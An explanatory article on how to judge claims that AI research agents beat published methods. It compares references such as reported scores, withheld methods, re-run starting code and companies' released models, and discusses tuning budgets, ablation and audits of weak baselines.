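# Judging whether an AI research agent has beaten a published method

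## What research agents do and what they are compared with

A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes ideas, writes and runs code, and revises its work with little or no human help. Most of the agents discussed here work on machine learning, where an experiment can run entirely on a computer and produce a score, such as the share of photographs that a model labels correctly. Human researchers have published methods for the same problems, along with the scores those methods reached. An evaluator can therefore compare the agent's score with the published one, and when the agent's is better, people say it has beaten the published method.

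The reference method is the human method an agent is compared with, either as published or as someone has implemented it. An agent can score higher than the reference because it made a discovery, because it used a newer version of some software, or because it had more attempts, such as a hundred where the humans had ten.

### One run, from task to score

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a run step by step. Its benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) consists of 18 machine-learning research problems in ten areas, including privacy, fairness and causality. Each task begins with working code that implements an established method. The agent receives this code, a description of the problem, a list of the files it may edit, and the unmodified code's score. Its job is to raise that score.

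The examples in a task are split into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data. The validation data are kept out of training, and the agent, like a human researcher, uses them to compare versions of the program. The test data are used only for the final measurement. The metric is the quantity the evaluator measures on the test data, such as accuracy.

Each of the six agents that Zou and colleagues compared works in a loop of 100 steps. In each step, the agent proposes a change, a code editor writes it into the program, and the benchmark software runs the program and returns the validation score. Zou and colleagues chose tasks where a validation run takes at most 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so that all 100 steps finish within a few days. The agents use the same editor and software for running experiments. They differ in how they decide what to try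 next. Autoresearch, the simplest, keeps a change only when it improves the validation score. The AI Scientist v2 searches a branching tree of earlier versions and extends the most promising one, while OpenEvolve maintains a population of programs and has a language model mutate them.

After the last step, the software picks the version with the best validation score and runs it once on the test data. The agent has never seen these data or any score on them. With a hundred attempts on the same validation examples, some version will score highest partly because it happens to suit those examples, and it loses that advantage on new ones.

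Zou and colleagues ran every agent on every task three times, because one run is not a reliable basis for judging an agent. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same program gets different scores with different seeds. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the margins between the leading agents were small compared with the error from seeds.

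Settings, or hyperparameters, are the values that a researcher fixes before training starts, such as how far the model's parameters move at each update. Tuning is the search for good settings. A library is ready-made code that a program calls for standard operations, and its behaviour can change between versions. The state of the art is the best published score on a problem, and a reference method can fall well short of it.

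Evaluations also differ in the human work they compare agents with. FML-bench uses the starting code. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives the agent baseline methods from a published paper but hides the paper's own solution, which is the target to reach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) sets no target score. It took research questions from good work that was not yet public and gave agents a Linux machine, the ability to delegate to subagents and several AI reviewing tools. Experts then graded the finished papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. Every human intervention was logged, and one run needed three. An expert can notice a dull idea or a wrong explanation behind a good number, but expert grading is slow and two specialists may disagree. Much of the appeal of a plain score is that it avoids both problems.

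### Four meanings of "beat"

When someone reports that an agent beat a published method, the claim can be any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's score is higher than the number in the paper.
2. The agent's score is higher than the one the reference method reaches when the evaluator runs it again on equal terms.
3. An identifiable change of method caused the gain.
4. The method is new, and it works beyond the task on which the agent developed it.

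Suppose a published method sorts photographs of birds by species, and its paper reports an accuracy of 80.0%. An agent starts from the paper's code, uses its 100 steps, and submits a program with better settings and two other changes. The program gives extra weight during training to photographs that the model gets wrong, and it averages the model's parameters over the last part of training instead of taking their final values. In its write-up, the agent credits the weighting.

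An evaluator now takes some measurements, averaging each over five seeds. Changing the seed moves a single run's result by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

| Program | Accuracy on the test data |
|---|---|
| Reference method, as printed in its paper | 80.0% |
| Reference method, run again with the paper's settings | 80.9% |
| Reference method, run again after 100 tuning trials | 81.5% |
| Agent's submission | 82.0% |
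| Agent's submission without the weighting | 81.9% |
| Agent's submission without the averaging | 81.6% |

The agent scores two points higher than the published result, and this comparison doesn't require running the reference method. But the published run may have used an older library or fewer hours of training, or its tuning may have stopped once the method beat its own baselines.

When rerun with the paper's settings and a current library, the reference method reaches 80.9%. But the agent had 100 attempts at finding something better, and a comparison on equal terms requires an equal tuning budget, meaning the trials, compute and labour used to find good settings. After 100 trials, the reference method reaches 81.5%, which reduces the agent's lead to half a point, a quarter of its original size. That is still more than the variation between random seeds, so the agent has beaten the reference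 method on equal terms.

To find the cause, the evaluator removes one component at a time and runs what remains, a procedure called ablation. Removing the weighting lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, which a change of seed alone could produce, while removing the averaging lowers it by 0.4. The averaging, a change of method that the agent did not credit, therefore caused most of the gain. Anyone who believed the write-up and copied the weighting into another program would get almost no improvement.

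The claim fails in its strongest sense, because practitioners have averaged parameters in this way for years. The agent picked a known technique and applied it where it helped, as a good engineer would. If the weighting had produced the gain, the evaluator would also have had to search the literature for the same idea under another name and test it on other photographs and other models, since a new technique might work only on birds.

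An agent can beat a published method in one sense but not in another. If the paper had printed 83.0% and nobody could reproduce it, the agent's 82.0% would be below the printed number but still above the evaluator's own run of the reference method. The comparison with the evaluator's run would then be the better guide, if the evaluator had run the method correctly.

### Why laboratories measure this

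The companies that build these agents do AI research themselves, so an agent that could do that research could help build its own successor. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In its report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also argued in the report that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

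A win over a published method seems to be direct evidence on this question because the published method was itself research, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of win. In the bird example, a newer library alone raised the old method above its published score, without anyone doing research. If the agent's method leads when both are run under the same conditions, that shows at least that the agent searches well. If the agent produces a new method that also works beyond the original task, that is roughly what a human researcher would call a result.

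Laboratories' internal measures mostly cover things other than wins over published methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same main title, dated 18 November, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and none of its headings concerns such wins. The inputs are the amount of agent use, that use relative to the cost of human labour, and how researchers divide their time. Process covers research activity and the researchers' own views of working with AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and an index of model capability. OpenAI had said in its September report that figures for the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because the relation between code and research progress is uncertain.

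OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete real assignments on their own. For work that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026). The evaluator of the bird classifier also had to interpret an increase when more than one thing had changed.

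The November report relies on researchers' accounts to judge whether agents produce new ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, said that every idea they considered central came from a person, according to Infobae. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are more relevant to the strongest meaning of "beat" than a count of experiments is, but they depend on memory and on where each person draws the line between an idea and a modification.

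Judgements about this ability also have practical consequences, because OpenAI ties safeguards to capability thresholds, one of which concerns AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the new models, has a section on the evaluations for the "High" level of that capability. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets this level, the first of its externally deployed models to do so. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

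Forecasters also rely on benchmarks, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they rely on them too much. He criticises a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Naam argues that extrapolations from it greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks, partly because benchmarks favour clear-cut work that a machine can grade.

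The objection also applies to contests with published methods, where somebody has picked the problem, the data and the metric before the agent starts. The research institute Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These contests leave out most of the first phase. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by these phases in September, use in every phase had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

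## Choosing what the agent has to beat

In the bird example, the agent led the printed score by 2.0 points, a fresh run of the reference method by 1.1 and a tuned run by 0.5. An evaluator has to choose between such references before the agent starts, and the choice depends a lot on the time and resources each one requires. Copying a number from a paper takes a minute, while rerunning someone else's method takes hardware, working code and much more time.

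Four benchmarks from 2026 each took a different approach to choosing the reference that the agent has to beat. The agent's starting material also varies, from a dataset alone to a complete working program, and this affects what a win means almost as much as the reference does.

### A number from a paper

The reference that takes the least work is a reported score, which the evaluator takes from a paper without measuring it again. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) built the 20 tasks in *AIRS-Bench* on such scores. Each task combines a problem, a dataset and a metric with the best published score they could find for them. They started from the leaderboards of Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. They then looked up each score in its paper, checked that the metric and the data split matched, and replaced the score if they came across a better one. They say that keeping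 track of the best published results has become harder than ever.

The agent receives a description of the problem, the data without the test answers, the scoring script, and 24 hours on one graphics processor. It does not receive starting code, the published score, or the method behind that score. It may fine-tune pretrained models, which means training them further on the task. Writing all the code from scratch was hard in itself, and fewer than 60% of the runs ended in a valid submission.

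In the results of February 2026, at least one agent beat the published best on 4 of the 20 tasks. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents, built from six language models that were mostly old even then, among them GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Every agent had at least ten runs at every task, and a task counted as won if a single run came out ahead. These are the four wins:

| Task | Published method and score | Agent's method and score |
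|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | The language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned: 90.5% | gpt-oss-120b: RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa-v3, with a small third model to combine their outputs: 93.1% |
| Rate how similar two sentences are (rank correlation) | RoBERTa, fine-tuned with a new training objective: 0.85 | gpt-oss-120b: a weighted average of three models: 0.89 |
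| Work out what an ambiguous word refers to (accuracy) | The language model T5-3B, fine-tuned in 2020: 85% | gpt-oss-20b: DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned: 88% |
| Forecast ride-share data (average error, lower is better) | A general forecasting model, not fine-tuned on this dataset: 1.185 | CWM, Meta's code model: a small network trained on this dataset: 1.153 |

None of the beaten methods was a strong baseline. On the task about ambiguous words, the agent used much the same approach as the researchers did in 2020, but with a pretrained model that came out after their paper. The published forecasting model had never trained on the ride-share data, whereas the agent trained on it. The model's developers presumably wanted to know how well a general model forecasts without such training. Lupidi and colleagues present the solution in the table's top row as original, which seems generous, because combining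 several models with a simple one that weighs their outputs is a standard way to gain a few points.

All four are real improvements on the published number, but nobody measured whether the older methods would still do worse with the newer models and the same number of attempts.

A reported score can also be unfairly high. One task consists of mathematical word problems, and its published best of 94.2% came from a method of prompting GPT-4. The agents had to train their own model on one graphics processor. The newest pretrained model stored locally dated from 2021, though the agents could try to download others. Their average score was barely above the worst run. Losing to GPT-4 under those conditions is very little evidence about an agent's skill at research.

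A win over a reported score shows that the agent's score is higher than any the evaluator found in the literature. That may be enough for someone who only wants the most accurate classifier. But this is the weakest meaning of "beat", and the evaluator has to run experiments to support a stronger one.

### Baselines below and a hidden method above

An evaluator with only one published number to compare against also can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *ResearchGym* (February 2026) uses a paper's baselines as the lower mark and the paper's own method, which the agent doesn't see, as the upper mark.

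The builders began with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. A language model and some filters reduced these to 90, and people then chose five, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and retrieving images from text. The builders removed the new method from each paper's code and kept the datasets, baselines and evaluation scripts. To check that the published scores could be reached in the agent's setup, they put the removed method back, ran it, and got scores close to the published ones. AIRS-Bench provides no such evidence for its targets.

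The agent receives the stripped code, the baselines' scores and a results table with an empty row for its own method. In the main experiment it had 12 hours and $10 worth of calls to its language model, GPT-5. It could search only web pages from before October 2024, and the builders blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. In 1 of the 15 runs it improved on the strongest baseline, and that same run also passed the withheld method, which had earned a spotlight at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The task was to explain which parts of a time series a model's prediction depended on. The main measure had two versions, and the agent did well on one of them:

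| | CPD(A), higher is better | CPD(Z), higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Withheld human method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5 agent, best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

Choosing a reference includes choosing the metric. On CPD(A), the agent beat the human method by 27%. On CPD(Z), it did worse than both the human method and the baseline it had been given. The paper's headline gain of 11.5% over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain on CPD(A) and an 8% loss on CPD(Z). If the builders had scored this task on CPD(Z) alone, the agent would have won none of its 15 runs.

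The lower mark is most useful when the agent fails. In one task, the agent has to build a model that keeps learning new categories without forgetting the old ones. GPT-5 started with code for a baseline that scored 86.8% accuracy, and after 12 hours its best run scored 80.4%, which is worse than the baseline. Without the baseline for comparison, that result would look respectable, because it is about 91% of the human method's 88.0%.

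Keeping a method hidden, rather than having only a score to beat, also makes it possible to test whether the agent does better when told the idea. The builders ran the agent once more on each task with a short description of the human idea, without code or settings. None of these runs beat the baseline on the main measure. For the reinforcement-learning task, the description was of a model that generates artificial experience to train on. The agent's plan restated the idea correctly, but its generator never produced any experience, and the final score was 71 against the human method's 4,101. With one run per task, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-5 had more trouble making an idea work than finding one.

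The builders also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex inside their makers' own coding tools, with twice the time and money. Neither matched the withheld method on any of the five tasks.

A win of this kind doesn't settle whether the agent's method is better than the human one, because the scores at both marks come from the papers and nobody ran the two methods side by side with equal tuning. The code that the agent receives also seems to steer it. In more than 20 runs on the task about new categories, every method the agents proposed was a variation on one recipe under different names, which the builders attribute partly to the baselines that the agents could read in the code. An agent that starts from such code may be showing how well it can extend an existing line of human work.

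Even so, a win over a withheld method is better evidence of research ability than a win over a reported score. The target was a recent result that specialists admired, the agent had the same materials as the paper's authors, and the builders chose 2025 papers so that the solutions would probably not be in the models' training data. But there is little evidence so far, only one mixed win on one task.

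### The starting code, run again

To credit the agent only for its own changes, an evaluator has to run the reference too. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) did this with ten research programs, each of which trains or modifies a model in a different way. The agent receives the complete program, the starting model and a quick test it can run any number of times. It has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm.

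The agent's only output is source code. The evaluator runs that code from the beginning for up to 12 hours, then scores the resulting model with a test that the agent couldn't run. The reference is the original program, which the evaluator re-runs in the same way, on the same hardware and with the same time limit and test.

Chi and colleagues ask only whether the agent's code produces a better model than the existing code. They argue that this is the strictest comparison available because the two runs differ only in the source code, so any gain must come from what the agent wrote. A published number may come from a method tuned for a different test, and an agent might beat a company's released model by collecting more data than the company had. They also prefer this comparison to one against human experts' attempts, which METR's benchmark RE-Bench uses, because they don't want to make claims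 about the level of human performance.

Mostly it did not produce a much better one. They converted each task's result to a scale on which 0.1 is the original program and 1.0 is the best possible score. They tested six models at various settings for how long the model reasons, which made 29 configurations, and each configuration attempted each task once. The average over all 290 attempts was 0.166. By model, the averages were:

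| Model | Average score (original program = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 |

Claude Opus 5, the best of them, covered about a sixth of the distance from the original program to the optimum. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original. Those 124 include 19 attempts that produced no usable model and others that were only slightly worse.

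The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task that fine-tunes a small model to write code, only two of the 29 configurations scored above the original program when scores were compared to three decimal places. On weight averaging, which merges 72 trained models into one, 28 configurations did. On pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero (here about 70%), usually while trying to lose as little quality as possible, 27 did.

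The original programs for weight averaging and pruning do no training. The pruning program removes weights in a single pass, which leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1 is perfect). One agent added two rounds of training after the pruning and reduced the perplexity to about 13. The rules allowed this, and both programs had the same 12-hour limit. But the original doesn't need most of that time, because one-pass pruning is meant to avoid retraining. The agent's code produces a better model, as the benchmark requires, but it isn't evidence of a better way to prune in one pass. A specialist would want to compare it with other methods that retrain.

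Something similar happened with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a board. The original program uses reinforcement learning, in which the model plays and learns from its successes, and it solved 17% of the 512 test boards. Five configurations of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced models that solved all of them. These agents generated boards in bulk, labelled each step with its best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a sensible choice that a good engineer might also have made. But it works because a computer can calculate the best moves in Sokoban, so we learn little from it about how to improve reinforcement learning where no such solver exists.

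The comparison is also less strict than Chi and colleagues claim. They write that the original algorithm gets exactly what the agent was given, but this is true only of the final run. The agent also had four hours to try and test variants, and nobody spent that long looking for better settings for the original program. The reference therefore resembles the fresh run in the bird example, where the tuned run was harder to beat.

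An ordinary search over settings might have found some of the agents' gains. Chi and colleagues had a language model read every change the agents made, except Kimi K3's. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 253 changed how long the program trains or how often it saves its progress. In 141 of the 263, the agents adjusted only things like training time and settings, and left the way the model learns untouched. These submissions averaged 0.126, a little above the original program. The other 122, which did change how the model learns, averaged 0.226. However, the stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of those changes alone.

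This comparison is the strictest of the four about whether the agent's code made the difference. It is less strict about effort, and it doesn't guarantee that the method the agent has to beat is a good one, since a published research program can be much worse than the best known method for the same problem.

### A company's released model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's work with a baseline that has already had serious effort put into it, a company's own post-trained model. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but is bad at following instructions, and post-training turns it into a usable assistant. For some small models, companies release both the base model and the finished assistant. The agent post-trains the base model, and the result is compared with the company's assistant.

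There are four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, writing, health advice and function calling (producing a correctly formed command for other software). In each run, the agent gets one base model, one target test, ten hours on one graphics processor and internet access, but no starting code or training data. It must not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

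The March 2026 averages below give more weight to the tests on which the companies' own post-training had achieved the least.

| | Average of seven tests | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' released versions | 51.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent | 23.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 30.8% |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| Base models | 7.5% | 1.5% |

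The best agent tripled the score of the untouched base models but reached less than half the companies' score. With a few solved questions in its prompt and no training, the base model scored 18.1%, which is more than most of the agents reached in ten hours.

In a few narrow cases, an agent beat the developer's official release. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, against 84% for the official release. On difficult science questions, an agent trained Gemma to 33%, against 31% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues count that as a substantial gain, but two points on a multiple-choice test of a few hundred questions could be luck.

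Rank and colleagues advise care with these wins, because the agent and Google had different goals. Google wanted a model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. Training a small model for one of these abilities can damage the others, so its developers had to compromise. The agent's score for that run covers only function calling, so it could devote all its time to that and ruin the model's ability to hold a conversation without losing a point. Its 89% shows that a specialist version of Gemma can beat the general one at function calling. Google's engineers could probably have built such a specialist too.

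The function-calling test probably favours a specialist more than most tests do. It requires an exact format, and the base models score near zero on it, so part of the agents' gain may come from teaching the model that format.

However, the agent had far fewer resources. Official post-training can take thousands of hours of processor time and a team of experts, while the agent had ten hours. This makes its narrow wins more impressive as engineering, but the comparison is still flawed because no one can calculate how far the shortage of computing time offsets the easier goal. A fairer contest would give a human engineer the same base model, ten hours and the same single test. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the agent's Gemma on all seven tests to see how its scores on the other six had changed.

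The wins were also the best of many cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling across all four base models, far below the official 85.0%, and its results varied enormously from run to run.

These figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The best score on this benchmark was rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 had reached 23.2% by March. Rank and colleagues' March tests did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which lead the results of Chi and colleagues.

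### Matching the reference to the question

Much of the confusion about claimed wins comes from comparing an agent with one reference and then claiming something that the comparison doesn't show. Beating the starting code gets reported as "beating researchers", or a model specialized for function calling is treated as proof that agents can do a company's post-training. An evaluator can avoid some of this by using several references, since adding a published number to a re-run one takes no extra work. The table includes one comparison that none of the four benchmarks makes, against a reference method tuned as hard as the agent's.

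| What the evaluator wants to know | Reference that answers it | Who uses it | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the best score on record? | The reported score | Lupidi and colleagues | Whether the old method would keep up with newer components and more attempts |
| Can the agent match a strong paper without having read it? | The withheld method, with baselines as a lower mark | *ResearchGym* | Whether the human method would still lose after equal tuning |
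| Did the agent's changes improve the program it was given? | The starting code, re-run under the same conditions | Chi and colleagues | Whether tuning alone would have done as much, and whether the program was any good |
| Is the agent's method better than the old one? | The reference method, re-run after equal tuning | None of the four | Whether the method is new, and whether it works on other tasks |
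| Can the agent produce a better model for one purpose than the company's general one? | The company's released model | Rank and colleagues | What the agent's model lost elsewhere, and whether the company's engineers could have built the same specialist |
| Does the agent do better than a person in the same position? | Human experts who attempt the same task | RE-Bench | How good those experts were, and whether they had enough time |

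## Checking that the reference was tuned as hard as the agent's method

An agent that tries 100 versions of a program and keeps the best will usually score higher than a single run with fixed settings, even if none of its ideas are good. None of the four benchmarks gives the reference method as many attempts as the agent. In the bird example, equal tuning cut the agent's lead by more than half.

### Why more trials give a higher score

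Suppose a randomly picked setting of a method is equally likely to score 70, 72, 74, 76 or 78. A researcher who tries one random setting gets 74 on average. A researcher who makes five independent random picks and keeps the best result gets 77.2 on average with the same method.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a general formula for this effect. They treat each trial as an independent random draw of settings that produces a score V. The expected best score after n trials is then

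E[best of n] = Σ v × [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

The sum runs over every possible score v, and P(V ≤ v) is the chance that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials is v or less only if all n trials are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n trials fall below v leaves the probability that the best one is exactly v.

In the example, one trial falls below 78 with probability 4/5, and all five do so with probability (4/5)⁵, or 0.328. The best of five is therefore 78 with probability 0.672. The same calculation gives 0.250 for 76, 0.068 for 74, 0.010 for 72 and almost zero for 70. Weighting each score by its probability gives an expected best score of 77.2.

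| Number of trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 77.2 |
| 10 | 77.8 |
| 20 | 78.0 |

Five trials for the reference are nearly as good as an agent's hundred only when good settings are common, as they are in this table. Suppose instead that one setting in a hundred scores 82 and the rest score between 70 and 78 as before. The best of five trials now averages 77.4 and the best of 100 averages 80.5, so two people using the same method could expect results about three points apart because one ran more trials.

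The formula fits an agent only loosely, because an agent looks at its earlier results before choosing the next trial and so usually finds good settings faster than random search does. The formula is more useful for the reference. An evaluator can run 50 random trials of the reference, estimate the probabilities from their scores, and draw the whole curve from one trial to 50 without more runs. The curve can't show what more than 50 trials would achieve. It is also slightly too low near 50 trials, because the calculation in effect samples the 50 scores with replacement and sometimes misses the best one.

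The number of trials can also decide which of two methods looks better. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a small neural network at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. Each got 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with up to ten trials, and the network did with more. After 50 trials, the best score was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Someone who gave the network 50 trials and logistic regression five would have reported a larger gap, and someone who did the reverse might have reported that logistic regression was better. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a follow-up that examines Dodge and colleagues' method, describes the same danger, noting that a small model can score higher than a big one when both get few trials and lower when both get many.

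### What audits of human research found

Researchers were comparing new methods with weak references long before research agents existed. The paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence supports another, also proposed a new model and reported that it beat three others. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues ran random searches on all four models to estimate how much tuning it takes to reach each published score. The new model needed about 20 trials, and the simplest baseline needed 2. With many more trials, every model scored well above its published result, and which model did best depended on the number of trials. These estimates depend on search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, because the SciTail paper didn't give any.

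Such omissions were normal at the time. In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched. Readers of papers that left out these details couldn't tell whether the baseline had been tuned as much as the new method.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), the largest of these audits, reviewed physics papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Conventional solvers give approximate answers, and a user can make them faster by accepting less accuracy. The learned solvers are supposed to be faster still.

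McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a conventional one, and 76 of them claimed that the learned solver did better. They checked each of the 76 against two rules. The first was that the comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the second was that the conventional method had to be efficient for that problem. Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Twenty-five used an inefficient conventional method, and the other 35 broke only the first rule.

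Comparing solvers' speeds without matching their accuracy is a failure to tune the reference, because resolution, meaning how finely the program divides up space and time, is a setting of the conventional solver. Many papers compared the running time of a much less accurate learned solver with that of a conventional solver at the high resolution used to produce the training data. The conventional solver could also be many times faster at a lower resolution.

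The two researchers then redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. Nine of the new baselines were at least 100 times faster than the old ones, and seven beat the learned solver. Seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because the researchers mostly picked highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where conventional methods are probably at their best. The 79% figure is more reliable. It depends on two people's judgement, but they counted a comparison as fair whenever they were unsure. They also noticed that papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements, which is a good reason for an evaluator to be most suspicious of the largest ones.

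Both of those studies are old by the standards of AI research. More recently, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, audited optimizers, which research agents now often try to improve. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training examples into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

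Many of those papers compared their optimizer with AdamW at settings taken from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model of about 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues changed only AdamW's learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each update. This made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of those papers claimed for their new optimizers.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in the same way. For each optimizer, they started with settings close to those in its paper and varied one setting at a time through a fixed list of values. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped. In one example with AdamW, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. To measure speed, they estimated how much training data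 the tuned AdamW would need to reach another optimizer's loss. If AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the other optimizer, that optimizer had a speed-up of 1.4.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Measured on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters | Measured at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
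| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speed-up | not tested |

The claim for Soap was closest to the measured value, and its developers were among the few who had searched separately for good AdamW settings. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the code they used did not fully shuffle the training data.

Part of the shrinkage, the drop from 1.3 to 1.1, comes from model size rather than tuning, since Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW at every size. At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimizers also no longer produced better results on tests of reading and reasoning. After the longest training runs, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten such tests, and the one trained with Muon averaged 67.0%.

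Careful tuning doesn't guarantee that two studies will agree. Semenov and colleagues compared many of the same optimizers at about the same time and found that Mars did better than Muon, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. For the larger models, they also point to learning rates. They had searched more widely and settled on values between 0.004 and 0.008, while the other group had used 0.001 to 0.002. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two groups in the disagreement, and they call their investigation initial.

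These audits all concern methods that people designed. For agents, Chi and colleagues cite a test of Autoresearch, a simple agent that keeps a change only if the score improves. Its edits to a training program behaved like a search over settings and did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two standard tuning algorithms that use no language model. An agent like that could still beat a published score, but a standard tuning algorithm would have beaten that score by more. A tuned reference matters most when the agent's work amounts to tuning settings, as it did in more than half of the submissions that Chi and colleagues classified in their own benchmark.

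### A comparison with tuned baselines

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tuned the reference methods in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model edit programs and keeps the promising ones, to look for a better way to play many different games. The references were 15 published versions of Monte Carlo tree search. This method chooses a move by simulating many continuations of the game, running more simulations for the moves that look best so far. An exploration setting controls how many simulations go to the other moves.

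During the search, AlphaEvolve compared its candidates with one of these references, PUCT, with the exploration setting at its default of 2.0. A final comparison with untuned PUCT would have favoured the new algorithms, because AlphaEvolve had selected them for beating it. Before the final tournaments, Li and colleagues therefore tuned PUCT and 12 other baselines on the 50 games that AlphaEvolve had used for development. This raised PUCT's exploration setting to 5.0. The other two baselines adjust their own settings during play.

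They also chose the settings carefully. For each candidate value, they played matches against the method's default across all 50 games and calculated the average improvement, with a margin of error. They picked the value whose improvement was largest at the lower end of that margin, so that a value with a few lucky results would not be chosen. They then froze all the settings and moved on to games that neither side had used for development.

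Averaged over five runs of AlphaEvolve, the new algorithms still ranked above tuned PUCT in 65% of the training games, 62% of 19 held-out games and 70% of 360 games that a language model had programmed from written rules. When both sides used trained neural networks to judge positions, the figure was 53%, which is statistically a tie. These results are much better evidence for the new algorithms than a win over default PUCT would have been.

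But the tuning was unequal. Each run of AlphaEvolve evaluated about 6,400 candidate programs and cost roughly $5,400 in language-model calls. Most of the baselines were tuned by trying five values of a single setting. The 6,400 include helper programs with knowledge of particular games, so comparing the two counts exaggerates the difference, but it is still large.

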